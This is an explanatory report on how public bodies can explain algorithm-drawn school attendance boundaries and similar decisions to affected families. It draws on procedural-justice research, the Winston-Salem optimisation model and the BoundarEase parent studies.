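# Explaining algorithm-made public decisions to the people they affect: what they need to understand and when openness builds trust

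## What counts as an algorithmic public decision, and what is an explanation of one?

An algorithmic public decision is one in which a public body relies substantially on a computer procedure to determine who gets what. School districts use such procedures to redraw attendance boundaries and to allocate places at schools that families have chosen. Courts and welfare agencies use them to assess individuals. Most of the people affected had no part in building the systems, and few are experts. Researchers in computer science, law, psychology and political science have therefore asked what public bodies should tell them, and whether openness makes people more willing to trust or accept the result.

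When a US school district moves an attendance boundary, the line that determines which school a home address is assigned to by default, some families' assigned school changes. For example, a family whose address has always been assigned to the elementary school four streets away might get a letter in March saying that from August it will be assigned to a different school two miles away. Moving these boundaries, known as rezoning or redistricting, is routine. *BoundarEase* (Overney, Moe et al., 2025), a study of a rezoning tool for a large US district, cites an estimate that about 15% of boundaries change in some way each year. It also reports that 71% of students in 2016 attended the school presumably assigned to their address.

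The family will want to know whether the change affects only the elementary school or also the middle and high schools that follow it. They will ask why their home was reassigned when the other side of the road was not, whether the school board or a piece of software decided, and what they can do now. Somebody in the household will probably also ask whether the change was a good idea, which sounds a lot like asking why they were reassigned but needs a quite different answer.

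### Three kinds of system, and who decides

The software behind a rezoning is an optimiser. Planners choose objectives, which are quantities to minimise or maximise, such as total driving distance. They give each objective a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others, and add constraints that every plan must meet, such as a school's capacity. The program then searches for a map that does well overall. The plan covers everyone at once, so one street may be reassigned because a school on the far side of town is crowded.

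A program can draft maps, as one did for the rezoning of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, but an elected board usually makes the formal decision by vote. Telling the family that "the board decided" is therefore true but incomplete. Board members choose among the maps they are given, and whoever set the program's weights and constraints had a large say in which maps those were.

In school choice, families rank the schools they would like, the district gives some children priority (for example, those with a sibling already at the school), and lottery numbers break ties. A matching procedure such as deferred acceptance uses this information to assign places, so each family's own ranking is part of the reason for its result. The board or education department approves the rules beforehand, but nobody votes on individual placements, which follow mechanically once the rankings and lottery numbers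 are in.

Scoring and rule-based programs take facts about one person and return a number, such as an estimated risk of reoffending, or a yes or no on a benefit claim. A judge or caseworker often keeps the formal power to decide, but a busy official may follow the number nearly every time. In simple eligibility checks, an agency may send out the program's answer without anyone reading the file.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* that much of what researchers know about explaining algorithms comes from decisions about individuals. That is a reason for some caution in applying their advice to schools. A rejected loan applicant can use a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different, such as a higher income, for the result to change. But it is hard to see what the family with the letter could have done differently,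 other than live somewhere else.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Process transparency means disclosing how a body makes a decision: its goals, data and rules, and who decides. An outcome explanation is an account of why a particular person received their result. A justification gives reasons for thinking the goals and rules were the right ones. The framework that Lee and colleagues draw from research on fairness in organisations includes all three, under the names standards clarity, explanation of decision outcomes and standards validity, respectively.

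If the district publishes its objectives and the capacity of every school, it has provided process transparency, but the family still doesn't know why their street was assigned to a different school. If an official then tells them that their old school was 120 children over capacity and that their block was the closest to a school with empty seats, they have an outcome explanation. They may reply that the district should have put up temporary classrooms and kept the neighbourhood together. More detail about the calculation won't answer that objection. The district would have to justify its decision, and it may not have a good justification.

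An explanation can even make matters worse for the body that gives it. Lee and colleagues treat transparency as a way for people to judge a standard, and people may not find the standard fair. Their example of an invalid standard is an algorithm that uses race to decide who gets a loan. A clear explanation of that rule should lower anyone's opinion of the decision.

"What can we do now?" is a question about contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have the public body reconsider it. A letter may fully explain a decision without offering any way to appeal it. De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) observe in *It's Not Over When It's Over?* that researchers on legitimacy have tended to study the arrangements that lead up to a decision. Most families, however, start paying attention when the letter comes.

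### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is an attitude in which the family expects the district to be competent and honest and relies on it without checking. The district is trustworthy if it in fact deserves that reliance. A family may trust a careless enrolment forecast because the letter explaining it was warm, or distrust a careful planning team because earlier teams deserved distrust. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed three decades of research on fair procedures and warned that people can be manipulated because they value such procedures. A rise in trust after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was good.

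Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body had the right to decide and decided properly, even if they dislike the result. A parent may think the forecast is poor and still accept that an elected board has the right to draw the map. Legal authority does not guarantee this belief. In Eden Prairie, Minnesota, officials proposed boundaries that would give lower-income students of colour better access to well-resourced schools. Overney and colleagues recount that the boundaries passed, but the superintendent and most of the school board resigned under public pressure. They add that families who fight a rezoning often attack its legitimacy by pointing to a lack of transparency.

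### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is how fair people judge the process behind a decision to be, as distinct from the decision's result. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began studying it systematically in the 1970s, with experiments on legal disputes. Their central idea, control, has two parts. Process control is a party's influence over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision maker, and decision control is influence over the result. In MacCoun's summary, people who bargain keep both. In an adversarial trial, the parties present their own cases but someone else decides the verdict. When an inquisitor both gathers the evidence and rules on it, the parties have neither kind of control.

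*Procedure* (1976), by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, reviews experiments in which participants liked a third party to make the decision and liked procedures that gave the disputants ample opportunity to present evidence. Self-interest also played a part, as participants whom the evidence favoured were keener than the others on letting the third party control the whole procedure.

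At a public hearing on a school map, families can speak but don't decide the outcome, so they have some process control and no decision control. If an optimiser produces the map, they may have less process control than it appears, because a parent's comments change the draft only if someone turns them into an objective, a constraint or a different weight.

In a 1978 article described in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020), Thibaut and Walker also separated disputes by what is at stake. In a cognitive conflict, everyone benefits from the correct answer, so the aim is truth. In a conflict of interest, any solution that helps one side hurts the other, and the aim is justice. They thought a few important decisions involve both kinds of conflict, and proposed handling the questions of truth and justice in separate stages.

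Rezoning seems to be a mixed decision of that kind. It involves a question of fact, such as how many six-year-olds will live in a neighbourhood in five years, and a question of whose interests give way, such as whether some children should ride the bus for longer so that others can attend a less segregated school. A district that presents the longer bus ride as something the software worked out blurs the distinction between them. In three experiments, Sevier found that people were more willing to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the dispute, for example when an inquisitorial procedure settled a factual question.

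Thibaut and Walker had courtrooms in mind. According to *Organizational Justice*, an overview of the field, Gerald Leventhal extended the idea to the allocation of resources, which is closer to the case of school places. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) lists Leventhal's six criteria, and the right-hand column below applies them to the family's case.

| Criterion | Meaning | What the family might ask |
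|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Did the same rule apply across the road? |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | Did a board member's own street get special care? |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | Are the enrolment forecasts any good? |
| Correctability | Chances to put right an unfair or mistaken decision | Will anyone look again if the data are wrong? |
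| Representation | Those affected take part in the process | Did the district hear from renters, or only from homeowners? |
| Ethicality | Conduct in line with general moral standards | Did officials deal with us honestly? |

Tyler tested these criteria on 652 Chicago residents who had recently called the police, been stopped by them or been in court. Their judgements of fairness depended on several things, including whether the authorities seemed to be trying to be fair, whether the authorities were honest, and whether people had a chance to state their case. Only a third knew of any agency they could have complained to. Sevier takes four criteria from Tyler's work with the psychologist Allan Lind: voice (a chance to put one's side), neutrality, respect, and trust in the decision maker's motives.

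Thibaut and Walker thought people value a hearing mainly because it might change the result. Tyler and Lind thought people also value being heard and treated courteously as signs of their standing in the community. If so, a hearing may matter even to a parent who has no hope of winning.

### Does a fair procedure soften a bad result?

Outcome favourability is how good a result is for the person judging it. The theory's main prediction is that when outcome favourability is low, people will be angry less often and willing to go along with the result more often if the procedure is fair.

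A good deal of evidence supports this. In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 independent samples covering layoffs, pay freezes and arbitration hearings, among other settings. Procedure usually mattered most when the outcome was poor. In one experiment, participants did clerical work for fair or unfair pay, and they stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Most of the exceptions came from studies that measured how people rated themselves. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the samples in a meta-analysis because the reactions were too varied, so their review is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

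Field studies suggest that the effect can be large. MacCoun reports on litigants in nine US states who could accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial. Acceptance was more strongly associated with the judged fairness of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of .47) than with the size of the award (.20). In Tyler's Chicago interviews, judgements of the fairness of outcomes and procedures explained on average 24% of the variation in satisfaction and in views of the authorities that favourability left unexplained. Favourability explained about 1% beyond what fairness explained.

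The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues think this literature has led governments to expect too much. They ran 27 experiments in Sweden for *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, and then one more as a check. They varied the procedure and compared the decision with what each participant had wanted. In one experiment, 312 adults read that their municipality would, or would not, ban religious symbols in schools, and that either a referendum or expert administrators had made the decision.

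In that experiment, holding a referendum made people more willing to accept the decision by making the procedure seem fairer. With procedure and outcome each coded from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and perceived fairness had an effect of 0.378 on willingness to accept the decision. The product of these is an indirect effect of 0.108, which a slight negative direct effect reduces to a total of 0.097. Getting the decision they wanted raised people's willingness to accept it by 0.397, of which 0.074 arose because winners judged the same procedure to be fairer than losers did.

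The outcome had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the procedure had a significant total effect in seven of them. The experiment closest to a rezoning is probably the one in which experts decided how school classes would use a sum of money, with or without a discussion among the students first. Discussion made the process seem fairer, but its total effect on acceptance was 0.015, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.177 for the outcome.

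The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Tyler and the arbitration researchers asked people how fair the procedure was, and Esaiasson and colleagues show that people's answers depend partly on whether they won. A district can therefore learn little from a strong link between judged fairness and acceptance about what it would gain by changing its procedure. The decisions also differ, since a traffic stop or an arbitration hearing concerns one person, who meets the authority face to face, while a ban on religious symbols, like a school map, affects many people at once. For both reasons, the Swedish results seem the better guide to rezoning. School matching and case-by-case scores are more like the encounters Tyler studied.

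Procedure may still matter despite the results of the Swedish experiments. Most of them compared procedures that a reasonable person could accept, and contempt or secrecy might do damage that a choice between experts and a referendum does not reveal. The reported model also averages over winners and losers, although the theory's prediction is about losers. This averaging probably doesn't fully explain why the results fell short of the prediction. If half the participants in the religious-symbols experiment had lost, and procedure had affected only them, its effect on them would be about 0.19, still half the effect of the outcome.

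Explanation itself did better in separate research by the same group, a survey experiment followed by a real case. Esaiasson and colleagues found that politicians who listened and explained gained more acceptance than those who simply followed majority opinion, as long as citizens believed the politicians had paid attention to them. People who had not got the policy they wanted found that very hard to believe.

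## How does an algorithm redraw school boundaries, and which parts can be explained?

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools (WS/FCS), the fourth-largest school district in North Carolina, won a federal grant in October 2023 to redraw attendance boundaries that had barely changed in thirty years. It worked with university researchers on a computer program that redraws 67 boundaries together: 41 for elementary schools, 16 for middle schools and 10 for high schools. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in enough detail to trace how a street is moved from one school to another.

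The district wanted more efficient transport and a more even mix of richer and poorer students across its schools. About two-thirds of its students attend the school assigned to their address, and most of the others use school choice. The model assumes that every student attends their assigned school, so its results describe the students assigned to each school, who may differ from those who actually attend.

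### Planning units

The program assigns planning units to schools. Each unit is a small area whose homes all go to the same school at a given level. The team could have used about 6,300 census blocks, just under 300 larger census block groups, or just under 800 "segments" that the district had drawn some 13 years earlier to follow neighbourhoods. The segments reflected local knowledge, but the district had drawn them partly around the existing boundaries. The project's steering committee of school board members and other community leaders did not want to base the new map on the old one. The team therefore split the segments along block-group lines and merged the awkward fragments, which left about 1,500 units per school level. An elementary-level unit contains about 15 students on average.

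If a family is reassigned and the neighbours across the road are not, part of the reason may be that the edge of a planning unit runs down the middle of the road.

The program has to pick one school at each level for each unit. Even if every elementary unit had only two possible schools, there would be 2<sup>1506</sup> possible maps, a number with 454 digits. Nobody can list and compare them all, so the program needs a way to score a map and a way to search for better ones.

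### Four goals in one score

A lower score is better, and four goals contribute to it. For distance, the program takes the students whom the new map assigns to a school, adds up their driving distances to that school, and divides by the same students' distances to their current assigned schools:

distance term for school *s* = *w<sub>s</sub>* × (new miles ÷ old miles)

A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.95 means 5% less driving. The weight *w<sub>s</sub>* sets how much this goal counts at this school.

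For socioeconomic balance, let *p<sub>s</sub>* be the share of a school's assigned students who have low socioeconomic status, and *P* the share across all the district's schools at that level. The imbalance is the gap between them:

*d<sub>s</sub>* = |*p<sub>s</sub>* − *P*|

balance term for school *s* = *w<sub>s</sub>* × max(*d<sub>s</sub>*, 0.15)

The 0.15 is a margin within which the program ignores differences. *P* is about 50%, so a school where 80% of students have low status has an imbalance of 0.30, and the score improves if that share falls to 70%. A school at 60% scores the same as one at 50%. This directs the program towards the most unbalanced schools. The idea comes from desegregation cases in which courts required each school's enrolment to fall within some margin of the district's overall make-up.

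Compactness is simpler. The program counts the pairs of adjacent units that go to different schools, and a ragged boundary separates more pairs than a smooth one.

The fourth goal concerns feeder patterns, the sequence of elementary, middle and high schools assigned to each address. The program counts how many middle schools each elementary school's students would go on to, and how many high schools each middle school's students would go on to. A school counts even if only one student would go there. Moving a middle school boundary can split up elementary classmates even if their elementary school's boundary hasn't changed, so the program has to redraw all three levels together.

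The complete score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ *b* × *f*, over every goal and every school level

Here *f* is the total of one goal's terms at one level, and *b* is a calibration factor. Some such factor is necessary because a ratio of miles, a gap between percentages and a count of links are on different scales. The team ran the program once for each goal alone, saw how much that goal could change, and set

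*b* = 1 ÷ (*N* × *m*)

where *N* is the number of terms and *m* is the average size of the change per term, ignoring its direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distance-only run changed the distance ratio by 0.10 at the average school, and the balance-only run changed imbalance by 0.05. A change of 0.01 in imbalance would then count for twice as much as a change of 0.01 in the distance ratio, before any other weights.

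Calibration sets how many extra miles of travel the program accepts for a given gain in integration. Guan and colleagues considered repeatedly rerunning the full model until progress toward each goal was comparable, but judged that this would take too much computation. That method might have produced a different tradeoff and a different map.

### Rules that every map must meet

A constraint rules out any map that violates it, however well the map scores. In Winston-Salem, the travel constraint allowed a student's drive to double at most, so a family living two miles from its current school could be assigned to one up to four miles away. The team applied this limit before the search by removing every pairing of a unit with a school too far from it. The limit is easy to explain, because a parent who asks about a distant school can learn that it was excluded from the start.

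The capacity rule allowed an overcrowded school to stay overcrowded. The upper limit for each school was its usable capacity or the number of students currently assigned to it, whichever was larger. The lower limit was 85% of the smaller number. A school with 600 places and 720 assigned students could therefore end up with anywhere from 510 to 720 students. WS/FCS told residents that none of its draft maps put too many or too few students in a zone, but the rule alone could not guarantee that, so a parent worried about crowding needs the figures for their school.

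Contiguity means, roughly, that each school's zone stays in one piece. If a unit currently connects to its school's zone, it must also connect to the zone of any school it is reassigned to. Another rule stopped schools from becoming more segregated, except within the 15-point margin.

The rules that constrain an algorithm can matter as much as its goals. In *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools*, Gillani, Beeferman and colleagues (2023) used an earlier model to simulate new boundaries for 98 large US districts. They let travel times rise by at most 50%, a limit they chose after asking 250 parents what they would accept. The median district could reduce segregation between white and other students by 14%, with about 20% of students changing schools. Letting travel times double raised the reduction to nearly 20%. Keeping the original travel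 limit but no longer requiring each school's zone to be a single connected area raised it to 35%, although nearly 45% of students would then have had to change schools. The connected-zone rule limited integration more than the travel rule did, though few parents would think of it as a decision about segregation.

### What the program found

Guan and colleagues ran the program on each goal separately and then on all four together, once with equal weights and once with weights specific to each school. Each version ran 30 times for up to ten hours, starting from the existing map. These are the results for elementary schools:

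| Map | Average drive (miles) | Dissimilarity | Feeder splits | Students rezoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's map | 2.20 | 0.62 | 59 | – |
| Distance only | 2.05 | 0.59 | 90 | 19.0% |
| Balance only | 2.16 | 0.54 | 105 | 19.9% |
| Compactness only | 2.16 | 0.61 | 83 | 14.6% |
| Feeder patterns only | 2.20 | 0.59 | 47 | 14.2% |
| All four, equal weights | 2.12 | 0.57 | 63 | 16.2% |
| All four, school weights | 2.12 | 0.57 | 65 | 16.3% |

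Dissimilarity measures how unevenly two groups are spread across schools, here students with low socioeconomic status and everyone else. It is 0 if every school has the same mix and 1 if the groups never share a school. If two schools have 100 students each, with 80 poorer students in one and 20 in the other, the dissimilarity is 0.6, because 60 of the 100 poorer students would have to change schools to even out the mix. A fall from 0.62 to 0.57 is a real improvement but leaves most of the segregation in place.

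The average saving of 0.08 miles per student also looks tiny because it includes the five in six students who keep their school and whose drive doesn't change. Averaged over the rezoned students alone, the saving is roughly half a mile each way. Some of them must save more than that, and others may have a longer drive than before, so a particular family can learn very little from the average about its own drive.

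The name "feeder splits" is slightly misleading because the figure counts every link from an elementary school to a middle school, so with 41 elementary schools it can't fall below 41. The school-weighted run worsened it from 59 to 65, while the equivalent figure for middle schools fell from 38 to 32, so the total across both transitions stayed at 97. After seeing early results, a member of the district's staff asked whether the program could make its other gains without adding splits, and the team made that an optional constraint.

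At the high schools, the combined runs shortened the average drive from 4.03 to 3.94 miles but left dissimilarity at 0.41. The distance-only run shortened it to 3.75 miles but raised dissimilarity to 0.53. Someone had to judge, rather than calculate, whether the lower dissimilarity justified an average drive about a fifth of a mile longer.

### Where people made the choices

*Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology* (Eynon and Gillani, 2025), co-written by one of the framework's developers, argues that the people who build a model shape the problem it addresses and the data it uses. The Winston-Salem definition of low socioeconomic status is an example.

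The team did not know which students were eligible for free or cheaper school lunches, a common measure of poverty, so it classified students by where they lived. It built an index for each block group by averaging five census measures: household income, home ownership, adult education, English proficiency and the share of two-parent households. It then labelled the bottom third of block groups as low status. These block groups were home to about 40% of students.

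District staff noticed that some rural areas, where many lower-income white students lived, did not have the label. The team added two more measures, one based on income alone and one on income and education. An area now counted as low status if it fell in the bottom third on any of the three measures, and the share of students with the label rose to about 50%. The new share better matched the district's other poverty indicators and its leaders' expectations. The new definition also changed which schools looked unbalanced, and so which boundaries there was reason to move. Under either definition, a well-off family in a poor area counts as low status, which may surprise parents who assume the district looked at their own income.

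The school weights came from a survey. The WS/FCS project web page, *Fostering Diverse Schools*, invited anyone in the community to answer once, in English or Spanish, until the end of 2024. Over 8,400 people ranked six factors for deciding which school a child should attend, including closeness to home, the social and economic diversity of the students, and moving up with the same classmates.

Respondents most often ranked a school's academic performance grade first, and many ranked special programmes and activities highly, but the model includes none of these. Guan and colleagues explain that including them would treat them as fixed, when a district can improve a school or move a programme. They also left out safety, which respondents raised in written comments, partly because parents have used the word as code for race. These reasons are defensible, but a parent who ranked performance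 first should still hear plainly that it had no direct effect on the map.

That parent's answer still counted, though perhaps not as they expected, because the team looked only at how each person ranked closeness, diversity and classmates relative to one another. Someone who put performance first, programmes second and closeness third was counted as a first-place vote for closeness. A goal's weight at a school was its share of the first-place votes from people connected with that school, so the three weights added up to 1. The survey did not set a weight for compactness.

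More than half of the responses came from white people, although only about a third of the district's students are white. The team corrected for this imbalance separately at each school. In a hypothetical school, half the students are Black but only 30 of the 100 respondents are. If 60% of the Black respondents and 20% of the others put diversity first, the raw weight for diversity is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the corrected weight is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The team also wanted to correct for income, given the purpose of the project, but had no data on the incomes of the district's families.

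The work on the weights had little visible effect. The two combined runs in the table are nearly identical, and the schools whose respondents cared most about a goal did not consistently make more progress on it. Guan and colleagues suggest that geography was one cause. Support for integration was often strongest at schools with many poorer students, but many of those schools are close together in the city centre, where no permitted boundary change could alter the mix much. If a district in this position told families that their survey answers had shaped the map, it would give them a false impression of the result, even though the algorithm did use those answers.

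The steering committee then chose three draft maps to publish. Map A was closest to the balance-only run. Maps B and C were closest to the school-weighted run with the added rule on feeder splits, and B allowed somewhat more travel. WS/FCS told residents that A did the most for diversity, B gave up a little diversity for much more efficient routes and steadier feeder patterns, and C gave up more diversity for slightly more efficiency. Describing these trade-offs makes a choice between whole maps fairly easy to explain.

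After the first comments came in, staff edited Maps B and C by hand. For example, WS/FCS reported that it had returned parts of the village of Clemmons to their previous middle and high schools because the drives had become much longer. Staff can explain an edit like that in a sentence. The board approved a later version in May 2026, according to WFAE's *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* (2026).

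### A counterfactual explanation for one block

To see what an explanation of a single assignment might look like, imagine that the program has only one block to place and can send it to North or South. North scores 1.0 on distance and 1.0 on imbalance. South is further away but better for the mix of students, and scores 1.3 and 0.4. Let *w* be the weight on distance and 1 − *w* the weight on imbalance:

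North: 1.0*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*) = 1

South: 1.3*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.9*w*

South has the lower score when 0.4 + 0.9*w* is less than 1, which means when *w* is below two-thirds. If the district weights the goals equally, South scores 0.85 and wins. The letter to the family could read:

> We assigned your block to South. The drive is 30% longer than the drive to North, but this assignment gives our schools a more even mix of students. We gave distance and an even mix equal weight. If we had given distance more than two-thirds of the weight, we would have assigned your block to North.

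A parent can follow this explanation without algebra. The family can't change *w*, but the board can, so the family learns which decision to dispute and how much the board would have to change *w*. The letter could also use a fact about the block. At equal weights, the algorithm would have chosen North if South's distance score had been above 1.6, meaning a drive more than 60% longer. The family could check that distance in case the district measured the wrong road.

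The letter does not say whether equal weights were right, which is a matter of justification.

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose the toy example has a third school, East, which scores 1.2 on distance and 0.75 on imbalance, so it is closer than South and better balanced than North. The program will never choose East, because East beats North only when *w* is below about 0.56 and beats South only when *w* is above about 0.78. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes the general problem that some reasonable trade-offs are out of reach whatever the weights. If a family asked "why not East?", the district would have to explain that its method of adding up the goals excludes East, and it might then want to reconsider the method.

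### Why a single street is hard to explain

In the real model, a block's assignment depends on other blocks too. Suppose South has room for only one more block, either A or B. At equal weights, block A scores 1.00 at North and 0.85 at South, while block B scores 1.00 and 0.80. Sending A to South gives a total of 1.85 and sending B gives 1.80, so the program picks the lower total and sends B to South and A to North. South was the better school for A as well, but A lost the place to a block its residents may never have heard of. The imbalance scores also change, because the mix at South depends on every other unit assigned there. With 1,506 elementary units, and middle and high school maps linked to them through feeder patterns, fully explaining one assignment means explaining more or less the whole plan.

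*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for calculating counterfactual explanations for plans of this type. Such an explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would produce the result a person wanted. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, finding one is harder than finding the best plan, which is already hard, and that this is true even when only one constraint may change. A computer has to solve the planning problem again to check a single proposed explanation. The paper's exact methods took up to a few hours on problems with at most 40 items to choose from.

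In October 2026, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten published a faster, approximate method in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*. They apply it to questions such as why a district did not get a health-care facility. An answer might be that the model would have opened one if the population had been 10% higher. In each of two sets of 50 facility problems, at least one of the methods they compared found an explanation for 41. They could not tell how close these explanations came to the smallest possible change, and they call exact explanations for larger problems "practically impossible".

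A district can give a simpler explanation by considering only the family's block and leaving the rest of the map unchanged. It could tell the family that moving their block back to North would put the school 12 students over its limit. This takes seconds to calculate, anyone with the figures can check it, and it answers what many parents probably mean by their question. But it doesn't explain why the district couldn't make room by moving another block out of North.

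The district could often have moved somebody else. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, give the example of a school with three places left and five applicants, two of them twins who will only attend together. There are four equally good ways to fill the places: the twins with any one of the other three children, or those three without the twins. Two leading commercial solvers, on their default settings, always left out the twins, for no clear reason. A lottery among the four solutions could have given every child a 60% chance of a place.

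Ties also affect what a counterfactual explanation can claim. Engelhardt and colleagues call an explanation weak if the changed inputs would make the wanted result part of at least one best plan, and strong if every best plan would include it. In the toy example, a weight of exactly two-thirds on distance makes North and South equal, so the family might have got North. Any higher weight makes North certain. A letter should therefore tell a family they "would have" got a school only if the explanation is strong.

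The Winston-Salem runs show how much can depend on chance. The 30 runs differed only in the random seed, a number that affects how the solver searches. Guan and colleagues describe the results as stable, which is true of the averages, but a district adopts one map, and single maps varied more. The standard errors they report for the school-weighted elementary runs imply a standard deviation across runs of about 280 rezoned students and nine feeder splits. The seed alone must therefore have decided whether some children changed schools. The rise from 59 to 65 splits is also smaller than the typical difference between runs.

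The solver proved that its map was the best possible only in the feeder-only run, which took about ten minutes. All the other versions stopped at the ten-hour limit, and Gillani and colleagues had the same problem in most of their 98 districts. A district that calls a map from an unfinished run "optimal" is claiming too much. It can say that this was the best map the program found in the time allowed, and that a better one may exist.

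The repeated runs might help explain a move. A district could count how many of the 30 maps move a given block. If 28 do, the goals and rules give a strong reason for the move, and a family that objects would need to challenge those. If only 11 do, the program found 19 other maps of similar quality that leave the block where it is, and the family has a good case for asking the board to use one of them.

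## What do parents and other affected people say they need to know?

The most detailed evidence on what families want to know about a rezoning comes from one of the twenty largest school districts in the United States. Four high schools in the south of the district were becoming overcrowded, so the school board decided to open another. Staff then had to redraw the high school boundaries for an area with about 10,000 families. Over 15 months, the district published 18 proposals and collected around 10,000 pieces of feedback.

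Overney and colleagues interviewed 16 parents a few months before the board's final vote. They used the interviews to build BoundarEase, a website for exploring possible boundaries, and then watched 12 parents try it.

### Who the parents were

The district's student assignment team recruited the 16 participants in the first study through a working group of parents from the affected schools, whose members passed on the invitation. Five of the 16 belonged to the working group, and only four said they had been less active in the process. For the second study, the researchers approached 34 parents through the same team. Twelve agreed, and six of those had already taken part in the first study. The two studies therefore included 22 people, 21 of them women. None lived in a neighbourhood where most students had low socioeconomic status.

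Nine of the 12 parents who tried the website had been heavily involved in the rezoning, and they compared the work to a second job. If even these parents found the district's material hard to follow, parents with less time probably found it harder. Their approval of the website is weaker evidence of what other parents need, because it might not suit someone who first hears of the rezoning from a letter.

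### Which schools will my child go to?

Parents first wanted to know how a proposal would affect their address. The district offered an online map with layers that users could switch on and off, including the proposed high school boundaries, the existing boundaries at all three school levels and socioeconomic data for every census block. Eight of the 16 parents had trouble using it to understand a proposal. One of them, a member of the working group, said that even someone deeply involved struggled to tell what it showed. Another member had received 100 to 120 messages from strangers who couldn't use the map and asked her to look up their address and tell them their school.

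In BoundarEase, a parent types in their address and drags four cards into order of importance. The cards stand for the goals the board had set for every rezoning: socioeconomic diversity, distance from home to school, feeder patterns, and utilisation (how full a school is relative to its capacity). The parent then sees their home marked on a map and can switch between the current and proposed boundaries.

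Below the map, a short section for each goal shows the effect on the household beside the effect on the wider area. The distance section gives the child's current and expected travel times, and the number and percentage of students whose journeys would get longer or shorter. The feeder pattern section gives the household's present and future sequence of schools, and the number of students whose school would split between two or more schools at the next level. Overney and colleagues gave travel in minutes instead of miles because of what parents told them in the first interviews, although their estimates ignore traffic.

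All 12 parents said the site showed more clearly than the district's process how new boundaries would affect their own family and others. This is good evidence that looking up an address is easier than reading a layered map. It is weaker evidence that the parents understood the changes better, because the interviewers had built the site, the parents were comparing it with their memories of a long and bitter dispute, and nobody tested their understanding.

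### How did the goals produce this map?

BoundarEase shows each parent a map based on that parent's own ranking. The top goal gets a weight of 0.64, and the others get 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The weights come from softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four positions reproduce them:

weight = *e*<sup>score</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>4</sup> + *e*<sup>3</sup> + *e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>)

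Each goal counts about 2.7 times as much as the one below it, and the top goal counts about 20 times as much as the bottom one. An optimiser then draws the boundaries. It is adapted from the one Gillani and colleagues used in their 98-district simulation.

A ranking gives only the order of a parent's priorities, so the formula has to assign their weights. In the earlier example, a block could go to North, which is closer, or to South, which is better for the mix of students. South wins unless distance has more than two-thirds of the two goals' combined weight. If a parent ranks distance first and diversity second, distance gets 0.64 of the combined 0.88, or 73%. The site would therefore show the block going to North, assuming the other two goals don't favour either school. A parent who cared only slightly more about distance than diversity would have preferred South, but would have no way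 to tell that the formula had given distance too much weight.

The parents rated the site before they heard, near the end of the interview, how an algorithm had generated the maps. Their ratings therefore provide evidence about how the site displayed a plan's effects, but very little about how well anyone can explain the calculation behind it. One parent wanted more explanation on the site of how the four goals had shaped the boundaries, because the map was about children as well as data. Another asked how the algorithm would handle people whose priorities conflicted, and pointed out that it did not account for problems with school buses. A third hoped that people who knew the area would help draw the maps.

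Some parents also disliked the idea of everyone seeing a different map. One said that people could only comment properly on a change if they all saw the same information. Another proposed a survey followed by a single map for everyone, with a statement such as "80% cared about feeder patterns, and that's how this proposal was created". Such a statement would have misled families in Winston-Salem, where the survey weights hardly changed the map.

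In the first study, two parents had already suggested organising the discussion around the board's four goals, and one of them wanted a published weight for each goal.

### What happens to everyone else?

Three of the 16 parents in the first study asked for more clarity about their own family, and five wanted to see the effects on the whole area. One of the five wanted to know how each proposal would change the socioeconomic mix of the community before she gave an opinion. Seven also wanted to know what other parents were saying. A district can't use these numbers to estimate how many of its families want information beyond their own case, because the sample included so many committed volunteers. But some parents do want this information and notice when it is missing.

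BoundarEase provided some of this information. In the second study, 82% of those who answered (consistent with nine out of 11) agreed that it helped them understand how a rezoning might affect others or what others cared about. But one parent still couldn't tell what would happen to a family at a different high school. Another wanted a full socioeconomic breakdown for every school. A third wanted figures for the entire district, so that people in her area would not feel singled out.

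The same parent saw a problem with the travel figures. A page might show that only 8% of students would have a longer journey without showing how much longer. Few people will mind an extra five minutes, but an average of 30 extra minutes is a serious burden on those families.

Another parent liked the percentages because she had watched people fight over their own longer journeys, and thought it would give them some perspective to learn they were in a 1% minority. It might, but districts should be careful about using percentages this way, because a family with an extra hour of travel a day has the same complaint whether 1% or 50% of families share it, and a small minority is easier to outvote.

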